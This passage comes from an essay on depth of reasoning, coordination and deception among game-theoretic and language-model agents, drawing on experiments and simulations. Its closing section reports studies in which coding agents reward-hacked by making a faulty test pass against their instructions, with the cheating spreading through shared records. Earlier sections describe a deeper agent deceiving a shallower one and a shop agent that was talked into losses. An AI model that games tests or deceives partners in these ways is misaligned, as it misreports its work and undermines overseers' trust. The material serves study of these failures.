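The first concerns order 0, since everyone else's behaviour depends on what it does. It has to attack, although it may wait for any fixed number of messages first, or attack at random with a probability above two-thirds. If order 0 never attacks, there is an equilibrium in which nobody does. The result of capping reasoning therefore depends on order 0's default behaviour, much as the weak optimiser's performance in the purchasing example depended on its default policy.

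The second condition limits how much weight generals put on others who are nearly as deep as themselves. Take any rising sequence of orders, such as 1, 2, 3 or 10, 20, 30, continued forever. Somewhere in it there must be an order whose members all give a probability below

$$\kappa=\frac{2-\varepsilon}{3}$$

to the other general being at or above the previous order in the sequence. This number comes from the payoffs. A general can tolerate at most a one-third chance that the other stays put. The danger comes from the lower of the two counts the other might have, which has a probability of $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, and multiplying that by $\kappa$ gives exactly one-third.

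Generals who believe that the other is exactly one order below them violate the condition, because in the sequence 1, 2, 3 each general gives the previous order a probability of 1. This is why the thresholds in the table keep rising. Generals satisfy the condition if they start from a fixed estimate of how common each order is and rule out only their own order and those above it. For example, if 1% of messages fail and every general thinks that at least 34% of others are order 0, everyone above order 0 attacks at any count of 1 or more.

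Strzalecki adds generals who have no limit on their reasoning and a correct belief about how many of their kind there are. If they make up less than a third of the population, they attack too, because the bounded majority makes attacking worthwhile. In this model, raising an agent's limit changes its behaviour only if its beliefs about others also change, while a change in those beliefs can be enough on its own.

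I doubt this supports limiting an agent's own depth of reasoning, because an agent with unlimited depth does just as well if it expects its partners to reason shallowly.

 

That expectation need not come from a low opinion of anyone's ability. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016) point out in *Bounded Reasoning* that a person may be able to work out what a rational opponent would think but still be unwilling to assume that the opponent is rational.

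### How people play

Experiments with people partly support the theory. In one that Strzalecki describes, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, people played a version of the email game several times with changing partners. In the early rounds, everyone who saw six or more messages attacked. But with repetition, people wanted more and more messages before attacking, until the number passed the maximum the experiment allowed and coordination collapsed. They may have come to expect deeper reasoning from others, or have had more time to think. Either way, the protection faded with practice, which is a concern for agents that meet the same situation thousands of times.

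*Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016) studies related games in which an attack succeeds only if enough players join, and players have public or private information about the target. Models of limited depth of reasoning reproduce the main experimental results, including people's tendency to attack once their information passes a threshold. Equilibrium theory incorrectly predicts the effects of public and private information.

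*Information quality and regime change*, a later experiment with 160 people by Helland, Iachan and colleagues, found that equilibrium theory can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Players in groups of ten received private signals about a number between 0 and 100. The higher the number, the fewer attackers an attack needed and the more each attacker gained if it succeeded. At 50, for example, an attack needed five of the ten players, and each attacker gained 30 units if it succeeded and lost 20 if it failed. In equilibrium, noisier signals should make players bolder, lowering the signal at which they attack from 41.4 to 37.8, but the real players became more cautious. A model with limited depth of reasoning and some aversion to risk could explain this.

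Both results are evidence that people reason to a limited depth, but not that doing so benefits them. Successful coordination can also be bad for everyone else, since these games describe bank runs and attacks on currencies too.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) describes the clearest case of shallow reasoning doing harm. In its game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. They can meet in the canteen if both arrive before 9:00, and otherwise must go to their offices. Someone who arrives at 8:50 might have a colleague arriving at 9:00, who must go to the office. Someone who arrives at 8:40 might have a colleague arriving at 8:50, who faces that uncertainty, and so on back to the earliest possible arrival. The only strategy that never separates the two is for both to go to the office every day.

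Players started with a bonus of $10. A round cost a confident player 1 cent if both chose the canteen, 2 cents if both chose the office, and $9.21 if they chose differently. Two players who both went to the office in all ten rounds would each have kept $9.80. The 680 people who played online for money kept $2.36 on average, and 52.8% lost everything. About 90% chose the canteen at 8:40 and about half did at 8:50. Bad experiences barely helped. Players who had them went to the canteen a little less often, but their later failures happened at earlier arrival times. When participants were asked what time they could have agreed on as safe, fewer than 4% answered that no such time existed.

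Shallow reasoning works in the email game but leads to heavy losses in the canteen game because the two games share the same logic but differ in their odds and stakes. In the email game, two order 10 generals end up on opposite sides of their thresholds in fewer than 1% of cases, and attacking alone loses twice what a joint attack gains. In the canteen game, colleagues who go to the canteen whenever there is time, to save one cent, end up apart in one case out of six. Over one round, that strategy leaves an average of $8.46, compared with $9.98 for going to the office.

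Two deep reasoners fail gracefully in both games. Each gives up a gain of at most 1 point or 1 cent per round and never suffers the large loss. Two shallow reasoners do better most of the time, but sometimes lose heavily because of one missing email or a bus that came ten minutes later. Limiting depth can therefore raise the average result while making the worst one worse. But with a shallow partner, deep reasoning protects a player only in the email game, where a general who stays put always gets 0. In the canteen game both players pay the $9.21 penalty, so someone who always goes to the office pays it whenever the colleague chooses the canteen.

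### Language-model agents of fixed order

In competitive games, reasoning more deeply about an opponent helps, but each added level helps less. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated agents in four such games and found that agents with first-order or second-order theory of mind clearly beat shallower opponents, while a third order added little. A deeper reasoner can gain in these games by outguessing or deceiving a shallower one. When two agents want the same thing, depth matters only if it changes how well their choices fit together.

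*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. The harness fixed each agent's theory-of-mind order at 0, 1 or 2 by having it first predict its partner's move as if the partner reasoned one order lower. In the simplest task, two agents chose between A and B for 15 rounds without communicating. Each got 5 points when their choices differed and nothing when they matched, so each could score at most 75.

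Suppose two agents need to choose different options, but both chose A in the last round, and each can see only that round. An order 0 agent responds to its partner's A by switching to B. An order 1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order 2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two order 0 agents or two order 2 agents therefore keep switching together between A and B and never coordinate. Two order 1 agents both stay with A indefinitely. But an order 1 agent coordinates immediately with an order 0 or order 2 agent, because one stays and the other switches.

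The results followed this logic exactly. With one round of memory, every pair one order apart scored 75 in all 30 runs, and every other pair scored 0. The table also includes a version in which agents saw a running count of their partner's choices, and three movement tasks, for which lower numbers are better. When the two agents in a pair have different orders, the figures are averages over both role assignments.

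| Orders | Points, one round of memory | Points, running count | Steps, open grid | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 29 | 30 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

In the grid tasks, both agents moved at the same time towards their own targets and could not share a square or swap places. On the narrow grid, one had to step away from its target to let the other past. In Overcooked, two cooks had to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. A run that reached the limit of 30 or 100 steps counted as a failure and was recorded at that limit, so a rounded average of 30 on a grid means the pair rarely or never finished.

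How well the agents' reasoning depths fit together mattered far more than how deeply they reasoned. Two order 0 agents failed as badly as two order 2 agents. Giving one agent in an order 0 pair an extra step of reasoning raised the score from zero to perfect, but giving it to both returned the score to zero. These results fit neither the view that shallower reasoning is safer nor the view that deeper reasoning is better.

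The failing pairs also did worse than chance: they scored zero, while two agents choosing at random would average 37.5 points. Agents that chose at random until they differed, and then kept their choices, would average about 70 without any theory of mind. The failing pairs stayed stuck because both agents applied the same rule to the same situation without any randomness. Mu and colleagues started each run with matching choices, because otherwise about half the pairs would have differed by luck and stayed that way. The zeros therefore measure how badly these pairs escape a deadlock, not how often they would fall into one.

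The rule that agents coordinate when they are one order apart doesn't always hold either. With only two options, an order 3 agent would behave like an order 1 agent, so it should coordinate with an order 0 partner three orders below. The pattern also became less clear when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's output more random. With one round of memory, pairs of orders 0 and 2 averaged 65 points, while pairs of orders 1 and 2 averaged only 54, close to the 50 expected from random choice. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment can't separate their effects.

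People show a similar pattern. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) studied a game in which two players want to choose the same concert but prefer different ones. The researchers gave people a test of strategic reasoning, labelled them as high or low scorers, and had them play within and across the two groups. Pairs from different groups coordinated more often than pairs from the same group, usually on the low scorer's favourite. The researchers' explanation is that the low scorer sticks to a first conclusion, and the high scorer anticipates this and gives way. This requires only that both players agree on who is the deeper thinker, even if they are wrong.

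### An agent that estimates its partner's order

If the right depth of reasoning depends on the partner, an agent could try to estimate the partner's depth as they interact. Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that models its partner in three ways, as a reasoner of order 0, 1 or 2. At each step, the agent uses each model to predict the partner's next move, adopts one prediction and chooses the action that fits it. It then checks all three predictions against what the partner did.

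In Overcooked, the adaptive agent first got useful evidence of its partner's order at the fifth step, when both cooks headed for the same square near the pot. An order 0 partner moved toward the square anyway, while an order 1 partner expected the adaptive agent to move and stayed where it was. From the next step, the adaptive agent made way for the order 0 partner and went ahead of the order 1 partner.

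Mu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing among the predictions. Follow-the-Leader always uses the prediction of the imaginary partner with the fewest past mistakes. Hedge picks an imaginary partner at random, with weights that fall by about 63% after each mistake. Both worked well with partners of fixed order, scoring between 70 and 75 in the two-option game. But two Follow-the-Leader agents paired with each other scored 0, because they began with the same record, responded to each failure in the same way and switched predictions at the same time. Two Hedge agents scored 68, because their random choices soon differed.

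Learning about a partner did not prevent the deadlock when the partner was learning in the same way. Developers often build teams from copies of one model, and copies with the same instructions will probably reason to the same depth, which is the combination that did badly in every task here. The simplest remedy is to give the copies different roles, for example by having the harness decide who goes first, or to let them talk, which these experiments did not allow.

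The adaptive agent also gives little support for limiting theory of mind. To respond to an order 2 partner, it has to simulate that partner's reasoning and then take one more step, which an agent with a hard cap on reasoning depth could not do. It therefore needs to reason more deeply than any partner it can handle, and to remember past predictions.

In ordinary work, agents often fail at a much more basic level. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) reviewed 242 records of language-model teams that other researchers had flagged for poor coordination. In 39 of them, an agent clearly acted without considering what a teammate knew, believed or was responsible for. For example, a coding agent scheduled a job by entering hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole hour, and the testing agent tested the schedule without checking whether its teammate had understood the format. Most of the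 other records did not contain a case clear enough to judge, so 39 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. None of these failures came from too many layers of reasoning, and a single step of thinking about the teammate could have caught the mistake.

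## Shallow models of others invite exploitation

The coding agent and the testing agent had the same goal, so their failure to model each other led only to a missed bug. When goals conflict, an opponent that reasons more deeply can exploit a shallow agent's predictable behaviour. The worst-case loss then depends on what the opponent can get the agent to do and whether anything stops the losses from accumulating.

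### Extortion with one round of memory

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player who remembers only the last round can fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0.

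A player's surplus is the amount by which its average score exceeds 1. One of Press and Dyson's strategies guarantees the player who uses it, the extorter, three times the victim's surplus. The table gives the strategy. The third column shows the extorter's probability of cooperating next minus its last move, where cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | Extorter cooperates next with probability | Change | Extorter's surplus minus three times the victim's |
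|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the third column is the number in the fourth divided by 26. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column therefore averages zero as well, which means that

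$$s_X-1=3\,(s_Y-1)$$

where $s_X$ is the extorter's average score and $s_Y$ the victim's. The victim's strategy plays no part in this argument. Press and Dyson prove the result by making a determinant vanish, so they call such strategies zero-determinant strategies.

If the victim always defects, both players soon get 1 per round. The victim's best response is to cooperate every time. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the victim averages 1.91 and the extorter 3.73. A longer memory would not help the victim, because Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent who remembers one round, any strategy based on a longer history produces the same scores as some strategy based on one round.

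This strategy cannot push the victim's average score below 1, though, because the two scores add up to at least 2 in every round. The extorter also has to leave the victim some reason to cooperate. If it demands five times the victim's surplus, the best scores are 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the victim, and the victim's best score falls towards 1 as the demand grows. Both limits exist because the victim can defect. An agent that always cooperates has no such protection, and would score 0 in every round against a partner who always defects.

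### Refusing a bad deal

Press and Dyson claim that only a player with a theory of mind can do better. They contrast this player with an "evolutionary" one, which keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score but never considers that the extorter might change too. In their simulations, the evolutionary player always ended up giving the extorter the full extortionate share. A player with a theory of mind can see that when it defects, the extorter loses three points for every point it loses itself, and it can hold out for a fairer split. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

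Refusal works only if the extorter can respond by changing its strategy. If the strategy is fixed, the victim gains nothing by resisting. A program too simple to reconsider is therefore a harder opponent than one that reasons about its victim. An agent could also refuse without representing anyone's beliefs, because a designer could program it to stop cooperating whenever its average score stays well below its partner's.

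People do refuse to cooperate with extorters, even when refusing lowers their own earnings. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what kind of opponent they faced. Half met an extortionate program and half a generous one. The students would have earned most by always cooperating against either, but they cooperated in only 34% of rounds against extorters, compared with 68% against generous programs. The extorters beat their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs did. When a student cut cooperation by 10%, the student lost about 1.1 cents per round and a strongly extortionate program lost 2.9 cents.

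*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result, with extortion earning more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. This fits Press and Dyson's account, since people gain little by resisting a program that will not change its strategy.

Extortion also does badly against itself. If both players insist on three times the other's surplus, the only possible surplus is zero, so each gets 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows that a population of extorters cannot last, because a newcomer who always cooperates gets 1.91 from them, more than they get from each other. A strategy can die out even if it wins every match. One zero-determinant strategy beat "Pavlov", which repeats a move that scored well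 and switches after one that did not, by about 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players earn 3 each from one another, so Pavlov drove the zero-determinant strategy to extinction.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports that in all but very small populations, evolution replaces extorters with generous strategies. Generous strategies reward cooperation, punish defection only mildly, and score less than a partner who defects. Simulated populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust of these strategies as chance would predict. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also reports that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution, but that it can help cooperation get started.

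These replies are reassuring about populations over many generations, but they offer little help to an agent that meets an extorter today. Adami and Hintze also found an exception, which is that zero-determinant players can be stable if they recognise each other, cooperate among themselves and exploit everyone else. They expect this advantage to be short-lived, because other players would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

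### How a deeper reasoner deceives a shallower one

A victim of deception acts on a false belief, unlike a victim of extortion, who can understand exactly what is happening and still have no better option. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates deception in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender divides one unit of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer.

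The receiver has order 1, so it assumes that the sender has order 0. (Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1, so their figures are one lower.) In the receiver's model, the sender either bargains, starting low and raising its offer after each rejection, or makes offers at random. The receiver does best to reject a bargainer's low offers until they improve, but it should accept any offer from a random sender, because rejection doesn't affect that sender's later offers.

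An order 2 sender can simulate this reasoning and exploit it. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, but the receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is as likely to offer a tenth as a half. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much the sender insisted on keeping.

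The receiver does not correct the mistake in later rounds because it never considers that the sender might be posing. The spacecraft filter had a similar problem when it kept processing new readings with a slightly wrong model.

### An alarm for behaviour the model cannot explain

A shallow receiver can notice that something is wrong without working out what. Alon and colleagues gave it an alarm with two checks. The first tests whether the offers look typical of any sender the receiver knows about. One version compresses the list of offers with an ordinary file-compression program and compares its compressed size with those of simulated lists, since a run of identical low offers shrinks far more than random ones do. The second tests whether the receiver's total reward is in the range expected from such a sender. If no known type of sender passes both checks, the receiver rejects every offer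 from then on.

Rejecting everything hurts the receiver too, but the sender can foresee it. To avoid setting off the alarm, the sender has to vary its offers and keep their total high enough. In one setting, this cut the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still posed as random and used its model of the receiver to stay just inside the alarm's limits.

A smaller ratio means a fairer split, but not necessarily a smaller loss for the receiver. Some settings cut the receiver's reward against a deceiver by more than half compared with having no alarm. Strict settings also flagged senders who really were random, and the receiver then gave up money when nobody was trying to cheat it. No setting was best against every kind of sender.

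For games where one player's gain is the other's loss, Alon and colleagues use a different fallback. Once the alarm goes off, the agent switches to the strategy with the best worst case, which puts a known limit on further losses however deeply the opponent reasons.

Both checks need a record of the whole game, because a random sender could also make a single low offer. A short memory would therefore disable the protection that a shallow reasoner needs most.

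### When suspicion becomes paranoia

Deeper reasoning is another defence, since an order 3 receiver can recognise an order 2 sender's pretence. But it can also lead an agent to see hostile intent in innocent behaviour. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who does not wave back in the street. The simplest explanation is that the friend did not see you. A deeper reasoner might conclude that the friend saw you and chose not to wave, and a still deeper one that the friend followed you there to upset you.

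In their simulations, receivers that reasoned too deeply for their partner mistook sincere behaviour for trickery, reacted against it and lost reward. This happened because they assumed that their partner reasoned exactly one order below them. Strzalecki's generals had trouble coordinating for the same reason, and the remedy is similar. An agent that can reason deeply should also allow for partners who don't. Shallow reasoners can be too suspicious as well, since an order 1 receiver also treats harmless partners as cheats when its alarm's checks are too strict.

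Suspicion can also make it harder for honest agents to communicate. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated buyers whose choices reveal to a seller what they want. Buyers with a theory of mind learned to distort those signals, for example by showing interest in an item they did not want so that the seller would charge less for the one they did. Sellers who understood this learned to reinterpret or ignore the signals. Buyers who choose honestly then have a harder time showing sellers what they want.

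All these agents are mathematical models, and the deceiver knows exactly how its victim reasons. A real deceiver has to guess, which should make the trick less reliable. But anyone can study a widely used language model by talking to it.

### A simulated company with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents notice partners who cheat them. Each agent ran a simulated start-up for a year, beginning with $200,000 and eight employees. It could see its last 20 turns and a scratchpad, a file of its own notes that the harness added to every prompt. The company earned money by completing contracts for six clients, about a third of whom were dishonest. After the agent accepted a dishonest client's contract, the work at least tripled, which made the deadline almost impossible to meet. These contracts paid well and carried no warning, so the agent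 had to identify the dishonest clients from the contracts it failed.

Only three of the 12 models ended with more than $1 million on average, and seven finished below their starting capital. Failure to detect dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, although there were at most 15 bankruptcies, with three runs per model. Half of the models accepted dishonest clients' contracts more often than chance. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never wrote a note about avoiding a particular client.

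Spotting these clients took very little theory of mind. The agents' instructions warned that some clients were unreliable, and a single command listed each client's past successes and failures. That list did not disappear after 20 turns, so forgetting alone cannot explain the losses. Many agents either didn't check the list or didn't act on it.

He and colleagues found that scratchpad use was the best predictor of success. But in the four models they examined most closely, taking notes was not enough to succeed.

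| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Notes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,270,000 | 0 of 3 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had usually blacklisted the dishonest clients by about turn 25, though in one run it later accepted a contract from one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule to take one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Spreading staff too thinly caused 41% of Sonnet's failed contracts, compared with 12% for going back to dishonest clients. Grok 4.20, with six days of money left, took a contract from a client with a success rate of zero. Gemini 3 Flash hardly took notes and failed all 12 dishonest contracts it accepted, but it completed enough honest work to absorb the loss.

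Letting agents see more of their history did not substitute for good notes. When He and colleagues raised the visible history from 20 turns to as many as 50, three of the four models they tested did best at 30 and GPT-5.4 did best at 20. All four got worse beyond their best length. They attribute the decline mainly to agents doing less per turn when they had more to read.

The benchmark capped the direct loss from each deception. A failed contract cost the company 35% of the advertised reward, or between $700 and $4,200 at the basic rates, and lowered its reputation. The lost time did more damage because the company still had to pay salaries. At the benchmark's typical salaries, eight employees cost about $47,000 a month, so a company that earned nothing would run out of money in a little over four months. Nothing limited how often the same client could cheat the same agent, so small losses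 from individual mistakes could add up to bankruptcy, from which the company could not recover.

A crude rule of dropping any client after two failures would have capped the total much earlier. If two of the six clients are dishonest and the agent takes one contract at a time, it can lose at most four contracts to them in the whole year. The agent would only have to count failures, not work out anyone's intentions. But an agent that often misjudges its own staff, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, would also drop honest clients.

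### Customers who talked a shopkeeper into losses

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated shop Vending-Bench, let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over the company chat. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window.

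Customers talked Claudius into many discount codes, then used those discounts to argue other prices down. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became a popular request, it quoted prices without checking its costs. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a good point and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

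It is unclear how much of this came from a shallow understanding of the customers. Anthropic attributes it to training that made the model too eager to help, in which case the model might have given in even to a customer whose motives it understood. Forgetting may also have contributed, since Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and a different harness. Claudius could now look up customer records, always saw what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before placing an order. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers these required procedures among the most effective changes and compares them to institutional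 memory. But it did not test the changes separately, and customers had grown tired of haggling by then.

A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, a weakness that Hyland and colleagues conceded in systems whose agents check each other.

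Claudius remained easy to deceive. An employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the organisation had voted for a name for the chief executive agent. Claudius believed it, then confused naming the agent with electing a boss and announced that an employee named Mihir was now in charge. The people running the project had to take back control. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law prohibits such deals.

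Factors outside the agent's judgement limited these losses. The shop was small, and people had to approve every purchase because Claudius had no access to a payment system. Collecting payment in advance protected it from customers who ordered and never paid, even if it couldn't tell they were lying. It had no similar safeguard against a false story about a vote, so a person had to step in.

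## How errors spread through groups of agents

Claudius made its mistake about the vote because it believed one employee. In a group of agents, other agents may repeat a false claim like this, and an agent that doesn't ask where they heard it will treat each repetition as independent confirmation.

### Counting one observation many times

Suppose ten agents take turns judging whether a supplier is honest. Each makes one observation, reads the opinions earlier agents announced, and then announces how likely it thinks the supplier is to be honest. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) analyzes what happens if every agent assumes that each earlier agent based its opinion only on its own observation.

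The calculation is easiest in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. Let $\ell_t$ be the log odds that agent $t$'s own observation would justify, starting from even odds. If everyone reasons correctly, agent $t$ announces

$$A_t=\ell_1+\ell_2+\dots+\ell_t=A_{t-1}+\ell_t$$

It needs only the latest opinion, which already contains all the earlier observations. A naive agent adds up all the opinions instead:

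$$A_t=A_1+A_2+\dots+A_{t-1}+\ell_t$$

The second agent still gets $\ell_1+\ell_2$, which is correct. But the third gets $\ell_1+(\ell_1+\ell_2)+\ell_3$, which counts the first observation twice, and the fourth counts it four times. In general,

$$A_t=\sum_{\tau<t}2^{\,t-1-\tau}\,\ell_\tau+\ell_t$$

In the tenth agent's opinion, the first observation has a weight of 256, the second 128, and so on down to 1 for each of the last two. The weights add up to 512, so half of the tenth agent's opinion rests on the first observation. Correct inference would give all ten observations the same weight.

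Suppose each observation is right three times out of four, so it shifts the odds by a factor of three. The table shows what happens if the first two observations are wrong and the rest are right.

| Agent | Odds with correct inference | Odds with naive inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 to 1 against the truth | 9 to 1 against the truth |
| 3 | 3 to 1 against | 9 to 1 against |
| 4 | even | 81 to 1 against |
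| 5 | 3 to 1 for | 6,561 to 1 against |
| 6 | 9 to 1 for | 43 million to 1 against |
| 10 | 729 to 1 for | over 10<sup>122</sup> to 1 against |

The first two observations are both wrong in one case out of 16, and naive agents then become certain of a falsehood. If only the first is wrong, they remain at even odds no matter how many correct observations follow.

Eyster and Rabin also simulated observations of varying strength, a few of them almost conclusive. About 11% of naive agents in tenth position were at least 95% sure of the wrong answer, compared with 0.2% of agents that reasoned correctly. Listening to others can leave naive agents worse off than an agent that knows nothing and always answers "50%". If the loss grows with the fourth power of the error in the announced probability, naive agents lose about 1/9 on average in the long run, while the agent that always answers "50%" loses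 1/16. With a squared loss, which punishes confident mistakes less, naive agents do better than that agent.

A naive agent has order 1 theory of mind, since it assumes that everyone else is order 0 and uses only their own evidence. (Eyster and Rabin call this level 2 because they count from players who choose at random.) Order 0 agents cannot herd, because they ignore everyone else's opinions. Adding another step of reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. An order 2 agent among order 1 agents can subtract the repetitions and recover the original observations. But if all the agents are order 2, each subtracts repetitions that the others never made. The fourth agent then gives the first observation no weight, and the fifth counts it three times in the wrong direction.

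Restricting what agents can see works better. If each agent sees only the opinion of the agent just before it, a naive agent reaches the same answer as one that reasons correctly, because it has nothing to count twice. In this case, a short memory makes up for a shallow theory of mind. However, this works only if each agent passes on its full probability, and false certainty can return as soon as agents see two earlier opinions.

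The evidence on whether people herd naively is mixed. In one experiment that Eyster and Rabin cite, more participants behaved like naive herders than like any other type, but a review of 13 sets of experimental data found that people generally follow others too little. Correct inference is also difficult. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe a result showing that in almost every setting, a rational observer should imitate a crowd only to a limited extent, and should often do the opposite.

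### A tiny mistake about other people

Naive herders make a large error by overlooking that other agents also listen to others. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) showed in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* that a much smaller error can be just as damaging.

In their model, a large population tries to learn some fact, such as the quality of a product. Each person receives one private hint at the start. In each later round, everyone meets a random person and sees which of two actions that person takes, such as recommending the product or not. The action depends on the person's beliefs and tastes. If everyone knows how tastes vary in the population, almost everyone eventually learns the truth. But for any possible quality, some arbitrarily small mistake about those tastes will make almost everyone certain of that quality, whatever the real one is.

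A simplified example shows how. Let quality run from 0 to 1, and suppose that when everyone believes it is $x$, a share $x$ of genuine customers recommend the product. However, 1% of the population are paid to recommend it regardless, and nobody allows for them. If people believe that quality is $x$, the share of recommendations will be $0.01+0.99x$. They take this share as a measure of quality, so their next belief is

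$$x_{\text{next}}=0.01+0.99\,x,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-x_{\text{next}}=0.99\,(1-x)$$

Each round, the gap between their belief and a perfect score shrinks by 1%. The table assumes the private hints start everyone at the true quality.

| True quality | Belief after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

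If only 0.1% of the population were paid, the process would take about ten times as long but end in the same place.

The beliefs drift away from the truth because no new information about the product arrives after the first hint. People learn only from each other's behaviour, which depends on what they already believe, so the product's true quality doesn't appear in the equation that determines where beliefs settle. Nothing reveals the mistake either, because once everyone believes that the product is perfect, they expect everyone to recommend it, and everyone does. Someone who tested the product alone, misreading each test by 1%, would end up only about 1% wrong.

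Frick and colleagues identify several conditions that prevent the collapse. One is a continuing supply of private evidence, provided it gets enough weight. In the example, if the true quality is 0.2 and people give 10% of the weight in each round to a fresh test of their own, their belief settles at about 0.27. If they give their own tests only 0.1%, it settles at 0.93. Stopping the exchange early also helps, as the column for ten rounds shows. If quality can take only a few values, such as "good" and "bad", a small enough mistake does no lasting harm, although the tolerable mistake shrinks as the number of possible values grows.

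Even a small minority who know the real distribution of tastes and exactly how many others are mistaken can also keep the rest close to the truth, if the others' mistake is small enough. If this minority is even slightly wrong about that number, the failure can return.

This is the clearest formal case of a small fault causing a large loss, but not every small mistake has an effect this extreme. In general, beliefs settle on one of a limited number of values, so they follow the truth only roughly. The people in this model reason to unlimited depth but start from a slightly wrong picture of each other, so their theory of mind is inaccurate rather than shallow. Checking the product would correct their error, but reasoning more deeply would not.

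### How cheating spread among coding agents

Language-model agents often work from a shared record, which lets them see each other's progress and mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which tested whether reward hacking (earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading) spreads through such records.

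Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited agents from treating test inputs as special cases and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that one input. In the team conditions, agents could open a file of their teammates' programs. In most of these experiments, the harness labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests the agents could see and "rejected" otherwise.

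Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table shows the results of a later experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
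| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

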